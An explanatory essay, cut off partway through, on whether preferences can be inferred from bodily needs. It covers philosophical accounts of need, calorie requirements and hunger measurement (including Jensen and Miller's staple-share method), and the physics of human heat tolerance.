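# Can some human preferences be inferred from biology rather than elicited?

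## Needs, preferences and the step from one to the other

People usually learn someone else's preferences by asking or by watching what the person chooses. Neither is possible with a stranger who lies unconscious in the snow. Almost anyone who found the stranger would still clear the airway, find a blanket and call for help, and would assume that the stranger would want this. The rescuer relies on general knowledge that human bodies die quickly without oxygen and more slowly in the cold.

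So it seems we can learn something from biology about what at least some people want, though how far this extends is disputed. Inferring that an unconscious man wants air is about as easy a case as there is. The harder cases involve people who are awake, have plans of their own, and sometimes refuse what their bodies require.

### Terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Economists call the preferences people report "stated" and those they show through their choices "revealed". Eliciting preferences means asking people about them or observing their choices. An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. Someone who reaches for a glass without knowing it holds poison has a revealed preference for drinking from it and, almost certainly, an informed preference against doing so.

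A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it. This is close to the usual sense among philosophers, many of whom, according to *Basic needs in normative contexts*, count a need as basic only if going without it causes the person serious harm, though not necessarily death. Needs are general, and different things can meet the same need. Rice and bread, for example, both meet the need for food. Each is a satisfier, a particular thing or practice that meets a need. Much of what people care about is which satisfier they get, and biology is little help in inferring that. The rescuer can infer that the stranger would want warmth, but not whether he would rather warm up in the church or in the pub.

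A biological floor is a minimum, based on facts about the body, that we presume a person does not want to fall below. Where it is set depends on the levels of intake, exposure or temperature at which harm begins or becomes likely. We would still learn people's preferences about everything above the floor by asking them and watching what they do.

### From a bodily fact to a reason to act

The rescuer's reasoning has four steps, which in an emergency nobody bothers to separate:

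1. *Bodily fact.* Human beings cannot stay alive and unimpaired without a certain amount of X.
2. *Harm.* If this person goes without X, they will suffer serious harm.
3. *Presumption.* This person wants to avoid that harm.
4. *Reason.* Other people therefore have a reason to provide X.

Claims about what the body needs are empirical generalisations. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, compares them to what gardeners know about roses. Gardeners see that roses do badly without water and infer that roses need it, and doctors reason about patients in much the same way. A sound generalisation can still fail to fit a particular person. Everyone needs food, but a pregnant woman and a middle-aged man with a heart condition need different diets, as McLeod (2014) points out in *Absolute Biological Needs*, and a few people need a dialysis machine. Timing matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of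 Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* separates dispositional needs, which people have all the time, from occurrent ones, which are pressing now. A man who has just woken from a good night's rest still has a dispositional need for sleep, but offering him a bed would not help him.

Calling something a harm adds a value judgement, though how large a one depends on what is at stake. McLeod distinguishes existence needs (without which the organism dies), welfare needs (without which it comes to harm) and perfectionist needs (without which it does not flourish). Whether an organism will survive without something is a purely empirical matter. Whether it will be worse off in some way short of death depends on a conception of health, and such standards matter more the further a need is from survival. Agreement also declines with distance from survival, and few needs are as widely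 accepted as the one in the following example. *Winter is coming*, a study of how lay people think about needs, opens with a cottage that is running out of firewood, where the cold would probably make the occupant life-threateningly ill, and remarks that nearly all authors would accept this as a threat to a basic need.

Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, imagines Felipe, whose life is flourishing until he contracts an illness. Without a transplant he will be in moderate pain for long periods and less able to pursue his projects, but he will neither die nor lose control of his life. Felipe says that he needs the transplant, and this seems true, so a threshold at bare survival or minimal functioning is too low for the everyday word "need". Fletcher is drawn to the view that avoiding any harm at all is enough, so a person with a headache can need a painkiller. Colton (2023), in *To Have a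 Need*, sets the everyday threshold at a life that is going well. A biological floor has to be lower than both of these thresholds, because people often accept headaches and periods of not doing well for the sake of other things. Some real needs, including Felipe's, will therefore lie above it.

Colton also deals with risk, which matters because a bodily threshold is often only the point at which harm becomes likely. People need seat belts and vaccinations even though many would come to no harm without either. For Colton, a person needs something if it is highly probable that, when the time comes, having it would make the expected quality of some stretch of their life less unsatisfactory and raise the expected total value of the life that remains. The second condition explains why nobody needs to skip a painful dental appointment, since skipping it would improve tomorrow but make the months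 afterwards worse.

Most of the difficulty lies in the presumption that the person wants to avoid the harm, which is a claim about psychology. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, held that there is some necessary but complicated connection between what people think they need and what they want. In her view, a person can fail to want something they judge they need, but cannot go through life never wanting anything they judge they need. If she is right, we can rely on the presumption over a lifetime but not at any particular moment, and only for needs that people know they have.

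Another problem is that a preference ranks one thing above another, and "wants to avoid harm" does not yet rank anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher James Griffin's example of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which their health requires, and an extension to their library. They know the facts and value the library more. Nothing suggests that they are indifferent to their health, and they would surely take the equipment if they could have it without giving anything up. Colton likewise grants that people sometimes rationally forgo a needed benefit for the sake of a larger luxury. The presumption is therefore strongest when a person would give up little by avoiding the harm, and the stranger in the snow would, as far as anyone can tell, give up nothing.

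### Is a need always for something?

Inferring a preference from a need requires an observer to establish the need before knowing what the person wants. Some philosophers deny that this is possible, because they hold that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to do Y" and that there is no need without a Y.

The political philosopher Brian Barry gave a well-known version of the argument in 1965. If someone reports that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what for, and the answer (to avoid sunburn) provides all the justification. Barry conceded that context limits the possible ends of some human needs to a narrow range, such as health. He thought this changed nothing, because need remains derivative and, in words the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, "the only interesting questions arise in connection with the ends".

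David Wiggins replied that the word "need" has two senses. In his example, which McLeod retells, a man says that he needs £200 to buy a suit. One can agree that the suit costs £200 and still answer that he does not need the money, because he does not need the suit. The man cannot refute this answer just by naming what he wants the suit for, as he could if every claim of need were short for a claim about some end. He would have to show that his life will be blighted without the suit. Wiggins argued that in this second, absolute sense, the meaning of the word already fixes the purpose, which is to avoid harm.

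This argument is open to challenge as a claim about what a word means. Fletcher observes that "need" does not seem to have different senses in "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination", as "bank" does in "river bank" and "savings bank". He treats "need" like "must", as a word that always means something is necessary by some standard, with only the standard varying. Ordinary speakers don't clearly side with Wiggins either. *Broad, subjective, relative* describes a survey in which lay participants divided over whether basic needs are what people require to avoid harm, and strongly denied that such needs must be objective or universal. The result is weaker than it looks, because participants may have been thinking of satisfiers, the particular things that meet a need, such as schnitzel or sushi rather than food. Even so, the meaning of "need" is a poor basis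 for claims about human bodies.

Anscombe wrote that to say an organism needs a certain environment is to say that it will not flourish without it, and that this is true of a plant whether or not anybody wants the plant to flourish. What somebody wants affects only whether the fact makes a difference to what they do. McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, builds on this by separating ends from outcomes. He can accept Barry's claim that whatever is needed is needed for something, because that something may be a mere outcome, such as staying alive, which nobody has to aim at. Plants and newborn babies have no aims, yet both need nourishment, and a baby has to receive it before it can grow into a being with aims.

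McLeod seems to be right about this, and the point weakens Barry's position less than one might expect, since Barry's main concern was to deny that needs alone justify action. It is a bigger problem for other writers. Antony Flew, whom McLeod discusses, thought that an incapacitated person's needs depend on what the person would want if they were not incapacitated. The rescuer would then have to know what the stranger would want in order to say what the stranger needs, and so could not infer the want from the need. Per-Erik Liss accepted that someone who is determined to starve to death, and therefore has no wish to eat, does not need food. McLeod's example of a hunger striker suggests otherwise, since the striker knows that he needs food, and his protest would make no sense if he did not.

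If needs exist without goals, the rescuer's inference can at least begin from the body alone. But a need established this way gives no information about what anybody wants.

### What naming a need leaves open

People can need something without desiring it, or the reverse. McLeod argues that people do not feel their needs but infer them, usually correctly, from feelings such as thirst and hunger. A man whose medicine causes thirst may feel an urge to drink without needing to. Someone with a stomach injury may need water but also need to avoid drinking it. A patient waiting for surgery can be hungry but not want to eat. Doctors often know of needs that their patients have never suspected, which is a large part of why people consult them.

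Another gap separates needs from duties. Hume complained in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. Needs seem to connect the two, since whether someone has a need is a matter of fact, and the need seems to require a response. Anscombe called the inference from what a plant is to what it needs "not at all fishy". But she accepted that nobody can get from there to "morally ought", a phrase she considered a leftover from the idea of divine law and would have preferred to drop. McLeod is equally cautious, allowing that a person may accept that there are absolute biological needs and still hold that only beliefs and desires can justify an action.

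Fletcher illustrates how a need can exist without a duty to meet it. If an unconscious person is severely dehydrated and nobody can bring water, then nobody has a duty to bring it, but the person still needs it.

To reach a reason for acting, the rescuer must add a premise. If the premise is that people should help others get what they want, the reason holds only if the presumption about the stranger's wishes is true. The rescuer could instead start from the premise that people should prevent serious harm when they can do so with little sacrifice. The argument then doesn't depend on the stranger's wishes, and the rescuer is no longer inferring a preference from biology at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans towards this second premise for emergencies. It discusses Soran Reader's view that needs make moral demands only within a relationship, argues that a stranger who has passed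 out can hardly be said to have one with the passer-by, and concludes that need alone can sometimes create an obligation.

### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of biology and human wants tend to slide between three claims:

- Facts about the body predict what people want.
- Facts about the body show what is good for people, whatever they want.
- Facts about the body justify acting without asking.

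A prediction about what people prefer, a claim about what is good for them, and a justification for acting without asking them each need a different kind of evidence. Testing the prediction means comparing it with what people say and choose, and a few exceptions do not refute it. Evidence about what is good for people comes from illness and death, together with some standard of health, so a child's refusal to eat vegetables is not evidence that vegetables are unhealthy. The justification is a moral claim, and it can fail even when the other two claims are true, most obviously when the person is awake and could answer a question. Acting without asking then invites the charge of paternalism, which is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. The justification can also hold when the prediction is uncertain. A rescuer does not need to be very sure that a stranger wants help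 if wrongly holding back would kill the stranger and wrongly helping would leave time to apologise.

All three claims are true in the snow example, which makes it persuasive but also a poor guide to other cases. A biological floor, as defined above, is a presumption about what people want, so its validity depends on whether the prediction is correct. Evidence that a shortfall is bad for people supports the floor only indirectly, on the assumption that people mostly want what is good for them.

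### Four questions for each bodily case

Food, temperature, sleep and poison differ a good deal in how well they support such a prediction. The same four questions apply to each:

1. *How do researchers set the threshold, and how certain is it?* A floor cannot be firmer than the measurements under it.
2. *Can people sense a shortfall, or a dangerous exposure?* If they can, asking and watching will already pick up much of what matters and the floor adds little. If they cannot, their choices carry no information about the danger. The floor then has the most to add, but what it predicts is an informed preference, which is harder to check.
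3. *What do people choose when they are informed and able to choose?* This is the most direct test of the presumption. Both conditions matter, since a person who goes without something they cannot afford has not shown that they do not want it.
4. *How far does the threshold vary between persons and places?* A floor set for the average body will be too low for some people and too high for others, and if the spread is wide enough a single number will mislead in both directions.

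## Calorie requirements and what hungry households buy

For more than a century, physiologists have measured how much energy bodies use, and economists have recorded what people buy when they have very little money. These two kinds of evidence often lead to different conclusions about who is hungry, even though food looks like the easiest of the four cases because nobody disputes that people need it. A floor for food could be based on either kind of evidence, and its level would depend on which was used.

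### How nutritionists set a requirement

The United States and Canada share a set of reference values for nutrients. To set them, committees first choose a state that each nutrient should maintain, such as normal growth. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Introduction to Dietary Reference Intakes*, the average requirement is the daily intake that maintains this state in half the healthy people of a given age and sex, and the recommended intake maintains it in 97 to 98% of them. The upper limit is the highest daily intake that is likely to be safe for almost everyone.

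Where requirements follow a bell curve, the recommended intake lies two standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around the average.) For many nutrients nobody has good data on the spread. The committees then assume a standard deviation of 10% of the average, a figure they take mainly from studies of resting metabolism. This gives:

recommended intake = average + 2 × (0.1 × average) = 1.2 × average

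Suppose the average requirement for some vitamin is 100 mg a day and the recommended intake is 120 mg, which is more than nearly everyone needs. A woman who takes in 110 mg would fall short of the recommendation but still have about an 84% chance of getting enough. The Institute of Medicine's *Introduction to the Dietary Reference Intakes* therefore warns against judging an intake inadequate just because it is below the recommended level. Recommended intakes are good targets for planning a diet, but they would make a poor biological floor because most people slightly below them come to no harm.

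The number also depends on what counts as enough. For vitamin C, the committee chose the amount that nearly saturates the white blood cells, although much less is needed to prevent scurvy. The Institute of Medicine's *Introduction and Background* contrasts this with the approach of a United Nations consultation, which gave some nutrients both a basal requirement that prevents detectable impairment and a larger one that maintains the body's stores. It adds that there are "many possible and equally legitimate criteria of adequacy". A floor meant to mark serious harm belongs near the basal figure, but the measurements alone do not determine where to place it.

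### Why energy has no recommended intake

People can safely take in more of most vitamins than they need, but any lasting surplus of energy becomes body weight. An intake high enough to meet the needs of 97% of people would make nearly all of them gain weight, so the National Academies' *Dietary Reference Intakes for Energy* (2023) gives neither a recommended intake nor an upper limit for energy. It provides equations that estimate a person's energy use from their age, sex, height, weight and physical activity.

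Even with all five facts, the estimate is imprecise. A 22-year-old woman who is 165 cm tall, weighs 63 kg and is not very active has an estimated requirement of 2,275 kilocalories (kcal, usually called calories on food labels) a day. Among women who match her on all five, 95% actually need between 1,803 and 2,747 kcal. If they all ate the average, some would slowly gain weight and others would slowly lose it.

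The National Academies' solution is to monitor body weight. If an adult's weight holds steady at a normal level of activity, their usual intake meets their requirement, so there is no need to calculate it. This works well for a healthy adult with enough to eat. But a steady weight shows only that intake matches expenditure, and a person who has become thin and inactive on a small ration can also have a steady weight.

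### From a minimum requirement to a count of the hungry

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) cannot weigh everybody, and it publishes a figure for the whole world every year. FAO's *Methodological notes for the food security and nutrition indicators* set out the calculation:

1. For each age and sex group in a country, FAO multiplies a standard metabolic rate per kilogram by a healthy weight for the group's height, and then by a factor for physical activity. Healthy weights and activity levels vary, so the result is a range, and FAO takes its lower end.
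2. It averages these lower ends across the population to get the country's minimum energy requirement.
3. It estimates how habitual energy intake varies between people, using a lognormal curve (a bell curve with a stretched upper tail). The average usually comes from national records of food production and trade. The spread combines differences due to income with differences in what people require.
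4. The share of the curve that lies below the minimum is the prevalence of undernourishment.

The method deliberately uses the lower end because a cutoff at the average requirement would count about half of a perfectly fed population as hungry, when those people eat less because they need less. But the lower cutoff can miss people who need a lot of food. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, objects that the minimum suits a sedentary life, while a rickshaw driver in India burns 3,000 to 4,000 kcal a day.

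By this method, an estimated 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, faced hunger in 2025, according to FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026). The European Commission's Knowledge4Policy (2026) gives a range of 608 to 696 million. FAO acknowledges that the method cannot identify which individuals are undernourished, and it does not report national rates below 2.5% because it considers them unreliable.

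The count of hungry people has also changed for reasons that have little to do with what people ate. Iversen (2025), in *Care, Control and Calories*, traces the calorie from a scientific instrument to a measure of global development. *Controversial calories*, an account of his work by the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), describes nineteenth-century factory owners as early users who wanted to know the least food, and so the lowest wage, on which a worker would stay productive. It also describes how FAO revised its model in 2012 and turned a rising trend in world hunger into a falling one. When FAO later obtained new data from China, its estimate for the country dropped from 10% to about zero. The calorie requirement was only one input in these calculations, and even with a perfect figure for it, FAO would not have known how much people were eating.

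Iversen argues that hungry people should have a say in how others measure their hunger. FAO already asks people eight survey questions about going without food for lack of money or other resources. By that measure, about 2.1 billion people were moderately or severely food insecure in 2025, according to UNICEF's summary of the same report (2026). Both figures can be right, since a household that fills up on rice and can afford little else may be food insecure without being short of energy. The gap between them roughly indicates how much a floor based on calories would leave out.

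### What hunger did to 36 volunteers

Population statistics cannot show how a food shortage changes what a person wants. The best evidence comes from an experiment that the physiologist Ancel Keys began at the University of Minnesota in 1944. The Allies expected to find starving populations in liberated Europe and needed to know how to feed them. Keys recruited 36 healthy conscientious objectors who agreed to go hungry for the study.

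According to *Modeling transitions in body composition*, a later analysis of 32 of the men, they spent 12 weeks on a normal diet, 24 on a restricted one and 20 recovering. By the end of the first phase they were eating about 3,490 kcal a day and their weight was nearly stable. Their routine included walking 22 miles outdoors each week. The restricted diet supplied 1,600 to 1,800 kcal a day, roughly half of what they had been eating, according to *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding*. The men lost about a quarter of their weight. Kalm and Semba (2005), in *They starved so that others be better fed*, report that most lost more than 25%, while *One Page* puts the loss at no more than 25%.

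The men's strength fell by 21%, and they complained of feeling old. *Tailoring nutrition therapy to illness and recovery* describes how they lost interest in sex, became obsessed with food and began to cheat on the diet, until Keys forbade anyone to go out alone. One volunteer, who had been slipping into town for milkshakes and ice cream, dreamed of cannibalism and threatened to kill Keys and himself. A few days of normal food in hospital restored his mood. *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function Contribute* reports that others became indecisive and reluctant to plan or join social activities, and that their depression scores rose. *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* also reports impulsive spending sprees and heavier smoking, and notes that the whole syndrome disappeared once the men ate properly again.

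So hunger changed the men's priorities as well as their appetite. Food became more important to them, while sex, company and plans for the future became less so. Some men broke the diet even though they knew what they had agreed to and had a reason to keep to it, which is good evidence for the presumption that people want to avoid serious hunger. But the men had ranked helping the starving above their own comfort when they were well fed, and some ranked a milkshake above helping the starving once they were starved themselves. Starvation helps shape what a starving person says they want, which is a reason to consider bodily facts as well as their answers. Those facts alone, though, would not have shown why the men volunteered.

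The sample consisted of fit men aged 20 to 33, each compared with his own earlier self. They also faced milder conditions than many of the people they were meant to represent. Some prisoners in the Nazi camps lived on 400 to 800 kcal a day or less for years.

### Which shortages people can feel

People feel a lack of calories within hours, but this isn't true of most other dietary shortages. For those, the answer to the second of the four questions, whether people can sense a shortfall, is much less encouraging.

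Salt is the clearest exception. In 1940 Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter described a boy of three and a half whose adrenal glands were failing, so his body could not retain sodium. He had kept himself alive by eating large amounts of salt, and he died within days of a hospital putting him on an ordinary diet. People may also have an appetite for protein. In *Testing Protein Leverage in Lean Humans*, Gosby and colleagues (2011) gave 22 volunteers similar-tasting menus that differed in protein content. The volunteers ate about 12% more calories when protein supplied 10% of the energy than when it supplied 15%, as if they kept eating to get enough protein.

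There is little sign of anything comparable for vitamins. In the late nineteenth century, many people in East Asia lived on polished rice, which lacks the thiamine found in the discarded bran, and developed beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart. Doctors found the cure by comparing diets; no craving for bran led the sick to it. In *Micronutrients and food choice*, Brunstrom and Schatzker (2022) revived the idea that humans possess some "nutritional wisdom". They showed people pictures of paired fruits and vegetables, and people tended to choose pairs that supplied more vitamins and minerals. Familiar culinary habits might explain some of this, and the result does not show that people can tell when they are short of a particular vitamin.

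A calorie floor does not address these hidden shortages either. According to Our World in Data's *What is undernourishment and how is it measured?*, undernourishment concerns only energy. UNICEF reports that anaemia, which often results from too little iron, affected 30.7% of women aged 15 to 49 in 2023, up from 27.6% in 2012. Many of those women were presumably getting enough calories.

Appetite also does not reliably stop people from eating too much. *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which 20 adults lived at the US National Institutes of Health for four weeks. Each ate ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals) for two weeks and minimally processed food for two weeks, in random order. The researchers matched the meals offered for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt,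 and let participants eat as much as they liked. Participants ate about 500 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained roughly 0.9 kg, while on the other diet they lost about as much.

A common explanation is evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that helped our ancestors in their surroundings harms us in ours. Eating heavily whenever rich food was available would have helped people who could not count on the next meal, but it does harm where such food is always within reach. Hall's trial did not test this history, and researchers still disagree about which property of the food made people overeat. Whatever the cause, the body signals a shortage of energy much better than an excess. A biological urge can predict what someone will reach for and still be a poor guide to their informed preference.

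### Reading hunger from the shopping

If people feel a shortage of calories, their purchases should show it. Jensen and Miller (2010) use this to detect hunger without knowing anyone's calorie requirement in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Measuring Hunger and Undernutrition*. They start from the headaches, dizziness, pain and poor concentration that people feel when they eat too little and that go away once they have eaten enough.

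In their model a household divides its money between two foods. Food 1 is the staple, the cheapest source of calories, such as rice. Food 2, such as meat, costs more per calorie and tastes better. The household buys quantities *x*₁ and *x*₂, which supply *c*₁ and *c*₂ calories per unit, and its satisfaction is:

*v*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *u*(*x*₁, *x*₂) − *f*(*c*₁*x*₁ + *c*₂*x*₂ − *s*)

Here *u* is the ordinary enjoyment of the food, *s* is the number of calories needed for subsistence, and *f* is a penalty that depends on how far total calories lie above or below *s*. Well above *s*, the penalty is almost flat, so an extra bowl of rice makes little difference. Below *s*, it rises more and more steeply as calories fall. Jensen and Miller chose a penalty over a hard limit because people can and do eat less than they need.

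A household that has spent its money as well as it can gets the same benefit from the last dollar it spends on each food. With prices *p*₁ and *p*₂, that benefit for food *i* is:

*u*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ + (*c*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) × |*f* ′|

The first term is extra enjoyment per dollar (*u*ᵢ is the enjoyment from one more unit). The second is relief from hunger, which is calories per dollar times the steepness of the penalty. The staple is by definition the food that supplies more calories per dollar. A household far below subsistence buys almost only the staple, because the second term is much larger than the first. When the household has plenty, the second term is close to zero and it chooses by taste.

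The share of calories from the staple therefore falls as the household gets richer. Jensen and Miller prove this by assuming that *u* is homothetic, which means that without hunger the household would buy the two foods in the same proportions at every level of wealth. Only the penalty can then change the mix as wealth rises. In reality, people might eat proportionally more meat as they grow richer even if they were never hungry. A more telling prediction is that the staple share should be high and nearly flat among the very poor, drop quickly once hunger eases, and then level off.

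The method is appealing because it works even when *s* is unknown and differs from person to person. A labourer who needs 3,500 kcal keeps buying rice until he has roughly that much, while a retired clerk switches to meat much sooner. The method also allows for illness. Someone with chronic diarrhoea may eat plenty but absorb little, so they will stay hungry and keep buying the staple, whereas a calorie count would classify them as well fed.

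### An example with rice and meat

Suppose a one-person household needs 2,000 kcal a day and has $1 to spend. A dollar buys 3,000 kcal of rice or 500 kcal of meat. The person wants as much meat as possible but treats 2,000 kcal as a strict minimum. If *r* is the number of dollars spent on rice, then 3,000*r* + 500(1 − *r*) = 2,000, so *r* is 0.6, or 60 cents. The rice supplies 1,800 kcal, or 90% of the total.

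When the budget doubles to $2, spending on rice falls to 40 cents and the staple share falls to 60%. The person still eats exactly 2,000 kcal, so a calorie count would not show the change.

If rice becomes more expensive, so that a dollar buys only 2,400 kcal of it, the person with the $1 budget can no longer afford the old basket. Buying less rice and more meat would leave them hungry, so they have to give up meat and eat more rice, even though its price has risen. Someone with only 60 cents has no meat to give up, so they eat less rice.

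| Budget | Rice per dollar | Spent on rice | Energy from rice | Energy from meat | Staple share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 3,000 kcal | $0.60 | 1,800 kcal | 200 kcal | 90% |
| $2.00 | 3,000 kcal | $0.40 | 1,200 kcal | 800 kcal | 60% |
| $1.00 | 2,400 kcal | $0.79 | 1,895 kcal | 105 kcal | 95% |
| $0.60 | 3,000 kcal | $0.60 | 1,800 kcal | 0 | 100% |
| $0.60 | 2,400 kcal | $0.60 | 1,440 kcal | 0 | 100% |

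Economists call it Giffen behaviour when people buy more of something because its price has risen. Alfred Marshall described it in 1895, crediting a Mr Giffen, and for the next century nobody produced convincing evidence of it outside the laboratory. Jensen and Miller (2008), in *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, tested for it among the urban poor in two Chinese provinces. For five months they gave randomly chosen households vouchers that made the staple food cheaper (rice in Hunan, wheat in Gansu), and surveyed what people ate before, during and after the subsidy.

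In Hunan, households ate less rice when the vouchers made it cheaper and more when the vouchers ended. The evidence from Gansu was weaker, partly because some households there were too poor to eat much besides the staple. Across the sample, the poorest and the least poor households bought less of the staple when its price rose, and those in between bought more (see table). This pattern is hard to explain unless people near subsistence protect their calorie intake at the expense of taste. The households' choices in this experiment are some of the best evidence that people protect a minimum energy intake.

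### Half as many hungry households

To use the staple share as a measure of hunger, Jensen and Miller estimate what it would be for someone who is only just getting by. It would be below 100%, because people also need protein, and they take shortages of both calories and protein to cause clear discomfort. Using local prices, they calculate the cheapest diet of rice, bean curd and cooking oil that meets a person's needs for energy and amino acids, the components of protein. For an active man of average build in China, who needs 2,554 kcal a day, rice supplies 84% of the calories in that diet.

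The share of calories that comes from rice in the cheapest adequate diet hardly changes from one person to another. It is 79% for a sedentary woman of 85, who needs 1,351 kcal, and 85% for a large, very active man of 25, who needs 4,264. The share is similar because a bigger body needs more of everything in roughly the same proportions. Using the share therefore answers the fourth question, about the variation between people that rules out any single calorie threshold. Jensen and Miller use a cutoff of 80% and treat households above it as probably undernourished. That cutoff suits Chinese diets and prices, and other places would need their own.

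They then apply it to the China Health and Nutrition Survey, which covered about 3,800 households in nine provinces and asked people to record everything they ate for three days. Among the poorest households, the staple share was almost 80% and did not change with small differences in income. Above roughly 225 yuan per person, the share fell quickly as meat replaced cereals, so the overall pattern matched the model's prediction.

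In 2000, 67% of households fell below the Chinese government's line of 2,100 kcal per person per day, but only 32% counted as hungry by the staple-share measure, meaning they got more than 80% of their calories from the staple. Between 1991 and 2000, a decade of rapid growth, the proportion below the calorie line rose from 53% to 67%, while the proportion above the staple cutoff fell from 49% to 32%. It would be odd if hunger had spread while people were getting richer and eating more meat, so the staple share seems the more believable guide here. The calorie line counts people who miss a fixed standard, while the staple share counts those who behave as though calories are their priority. Jensen and Miller do not conclude that the calorie line overstates hunger by a factor of two.

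### Taste before the recommended calories

The households that Jensen and Miller subsidised had been eating 20 to 40% fewer calories than recommended. They could have used the cheaper rice or wheat to close some of the gap, but they bought tastier food instead. Their calorie intake did not rise and may have fallen. The economists Angus Deaton and Jean Drèze documented in 2008 that average calorie intake in India, too, declined over decades of economic growth.

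These people had not lost access to food, so their choices bear on the third question, about what people want when they are informed and able to choose. The recommended calorie levels may be too high. People may need fewer calories than they used to, as Deaton and Drèze suggest for India, where machines and transport have replaced some hard physical work. Or people may accept a real shortfall in exchange for better meals. Food diaries alone cannot separate these explanations, because the purchases would be the same in each case.

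Jensen and Miller lean towards trusting the households. They suggest that if people no longer put much value on extra calories, policymakers perhaps should not either, which bears on whether aid should come as food or cash. This is reasonable for adults who can feel what they lack, but less so for harms that build up without discomfort, and still less for children, who eat what others buy. By design, the measure misses anyone who is short of energy but does not act on it. The idea that hunger hurts below some level comes from physiology, but only a person's own choices reveal where that level is, so the measure does not infer a preference from biology alone.

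The choices also depend on which foods people recognise as food. Even very poor households seldom buy the cheapest calories on the market. Jensen and Miller note that it remains a puzzle why people in poor countries neglect the cheapest staples, and that many people in China do not know how to cook millet. Millet would meet the need for energy, but it is of little use to households that do not know how to cook it.

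### Small bodies and lower requirements

Bodies may also adjust to scarcity. Jensen and Miller discuss the hypothesis that someone who needs 2,000 kcal but gets 1,800 for long enough becomes more efficient and needs only 1,800. If that happens without loss of function, a measured shortfall may harm nobody. Jensen and Miller describe the evidence as very unsettled and say there is little sign that the discomfort of hunger fades.

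The economist David Seckler made a version of this argument in the early 1980s, using the phrase "small but healthy". He argued that most people whom surveys classed as mildly or moderately malnourished were short because they had grown slowly on limited food, but that they functioned normally and their smaller bodies needed less. In his view, calling them malnourished meant judging them by the standard of a taller population. If he was right, many of the people who seemed to be going hungry were already eating as much as they needed.

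Nutritionists objected strongly. Coluthur Gopalan, a leading Indian nutrition scientist, complained that the doctrine recommended smallness only for the poor. Reynaldo Martorell argued in 1989 that the poor diets and repeated infections that stunt children are harmful even if being short is not. Being small is also a disadvantage, since small women have more difficult births and smaller babies, and small men can do less heavy labour, which is often the only work open to them.

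Height is nevertheless an imperfect record of past hunger. Children are usually counted as stunted if their height is more than two standard deviations below the standard for their age, and 23.2% of children under five met that definition in 2024. *What does stunting tell us?* argues that shortness has many possible causes and does not prove any one of them. Programmes that give children extra food have had modest effects on their growth, which suggests that food is only part of the problem. This supports Seckler's case less than it may seem to, because a child stunted by infection has still been harmed.

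Much of the dispute is about the age at which to measure calorie needs. Seckler was right that a short adult needs fewer calories than a tall one, but an adult's present requirement doesn't show whether they had enough to eat as a child. FAO calculates its minimum from people's actual heights, so a population that scarcity has made shorter gets a lower minimum, and fewer of its members count as undernourished for the same intake. The staple share can miss the same harm, because a small adult who needs little will switch to meat at a lower calorie intake and be classed as well fed. To detect the harm, a minimum standard for food would have to start from what children need to grow normally, which can't be inferred from their purchases because young children don't buy their own food.

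## Temperature limits for survival and for comfort

Finding out how many calories a body needs requires measuring bodies, but it seems possible to calculate limits on heat tolerance from physics, because physical laws limit how fast any warm, wet object, including a sweating person, can cool. In 2010 two climate scientists used those laws to calculate conditions that nobody could survive for long. Such a limit would be an unusually firm biological floor, since it would apply to everyone regardless of what they said or chose. Engineers had already used similar physics to try something more ambitious, calculating the temperature that people would like.

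### The heat balance

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it at the same rate to avoid warming up. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, writes the balance as:

*S* = *M* ± *R* ± *C* ± *K* − *E*

Here *S* is the heat that the body stores. If it is zero, body temperature holds steady, and if it stays positive, body temperature climbs. The other terms are:

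- *M*, the heat that metabolism produces, which rises with activity.
- *R*, radiation. The body radiates heat to cooler surroundings and absorbs it from the sun and from hot walls or pavements. In strong sunshine this gain can exceed the heat a person produces during light activity.
- *C*, convection, the exchange of heat with moving air. Air cooler than the skin removes heat, and hotter air adds it.
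- *K*, conduction through direct contact, for instance with a chair. It is usually small.
- *E*, evaporation. Sweat carries heat away when it evaporates, but sweat that drips off cools hardly at all.

When the air is hotter than the skin, convection adds heat to the body, and evaporation has to remove that as well as the body's own heat. Evaporation removes less heat when the air already holds a lot of moisture. Wet-bulb temperature combines air temperature and moisture in a single number. It is the reading of a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth while air blows over it. Water evaporating from the cloth cools the bulb, so the reading is lower in drier air. In saturated air nothing evaporates, and the reading equals the ordinary air temperature. Air at 43°C and 50% relative humidity (half the moisture it could hold) has a wet-bulb temperature of about 34°C. Air at 50°C and 25%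 humidity is hotter, but its wet-bulb temperature is about 31°C.

### Why the limit was 35°C

The calculation appeared in a paper by Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*. It starts inside the body. Core temperature is close to 37°C in everyone and does not adjust to the local climate. Heat flows only from warmer to cooler places, so the skin has to be cooler than the core, and the body normally keeps it at 35°C or below. The heat must then pass from the skin to the air. For skin that is wet all over, convection and evaporation together remove heat at a rate of roughly:

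cooling = *k* × (skin temperature − wet-bulb temperature)

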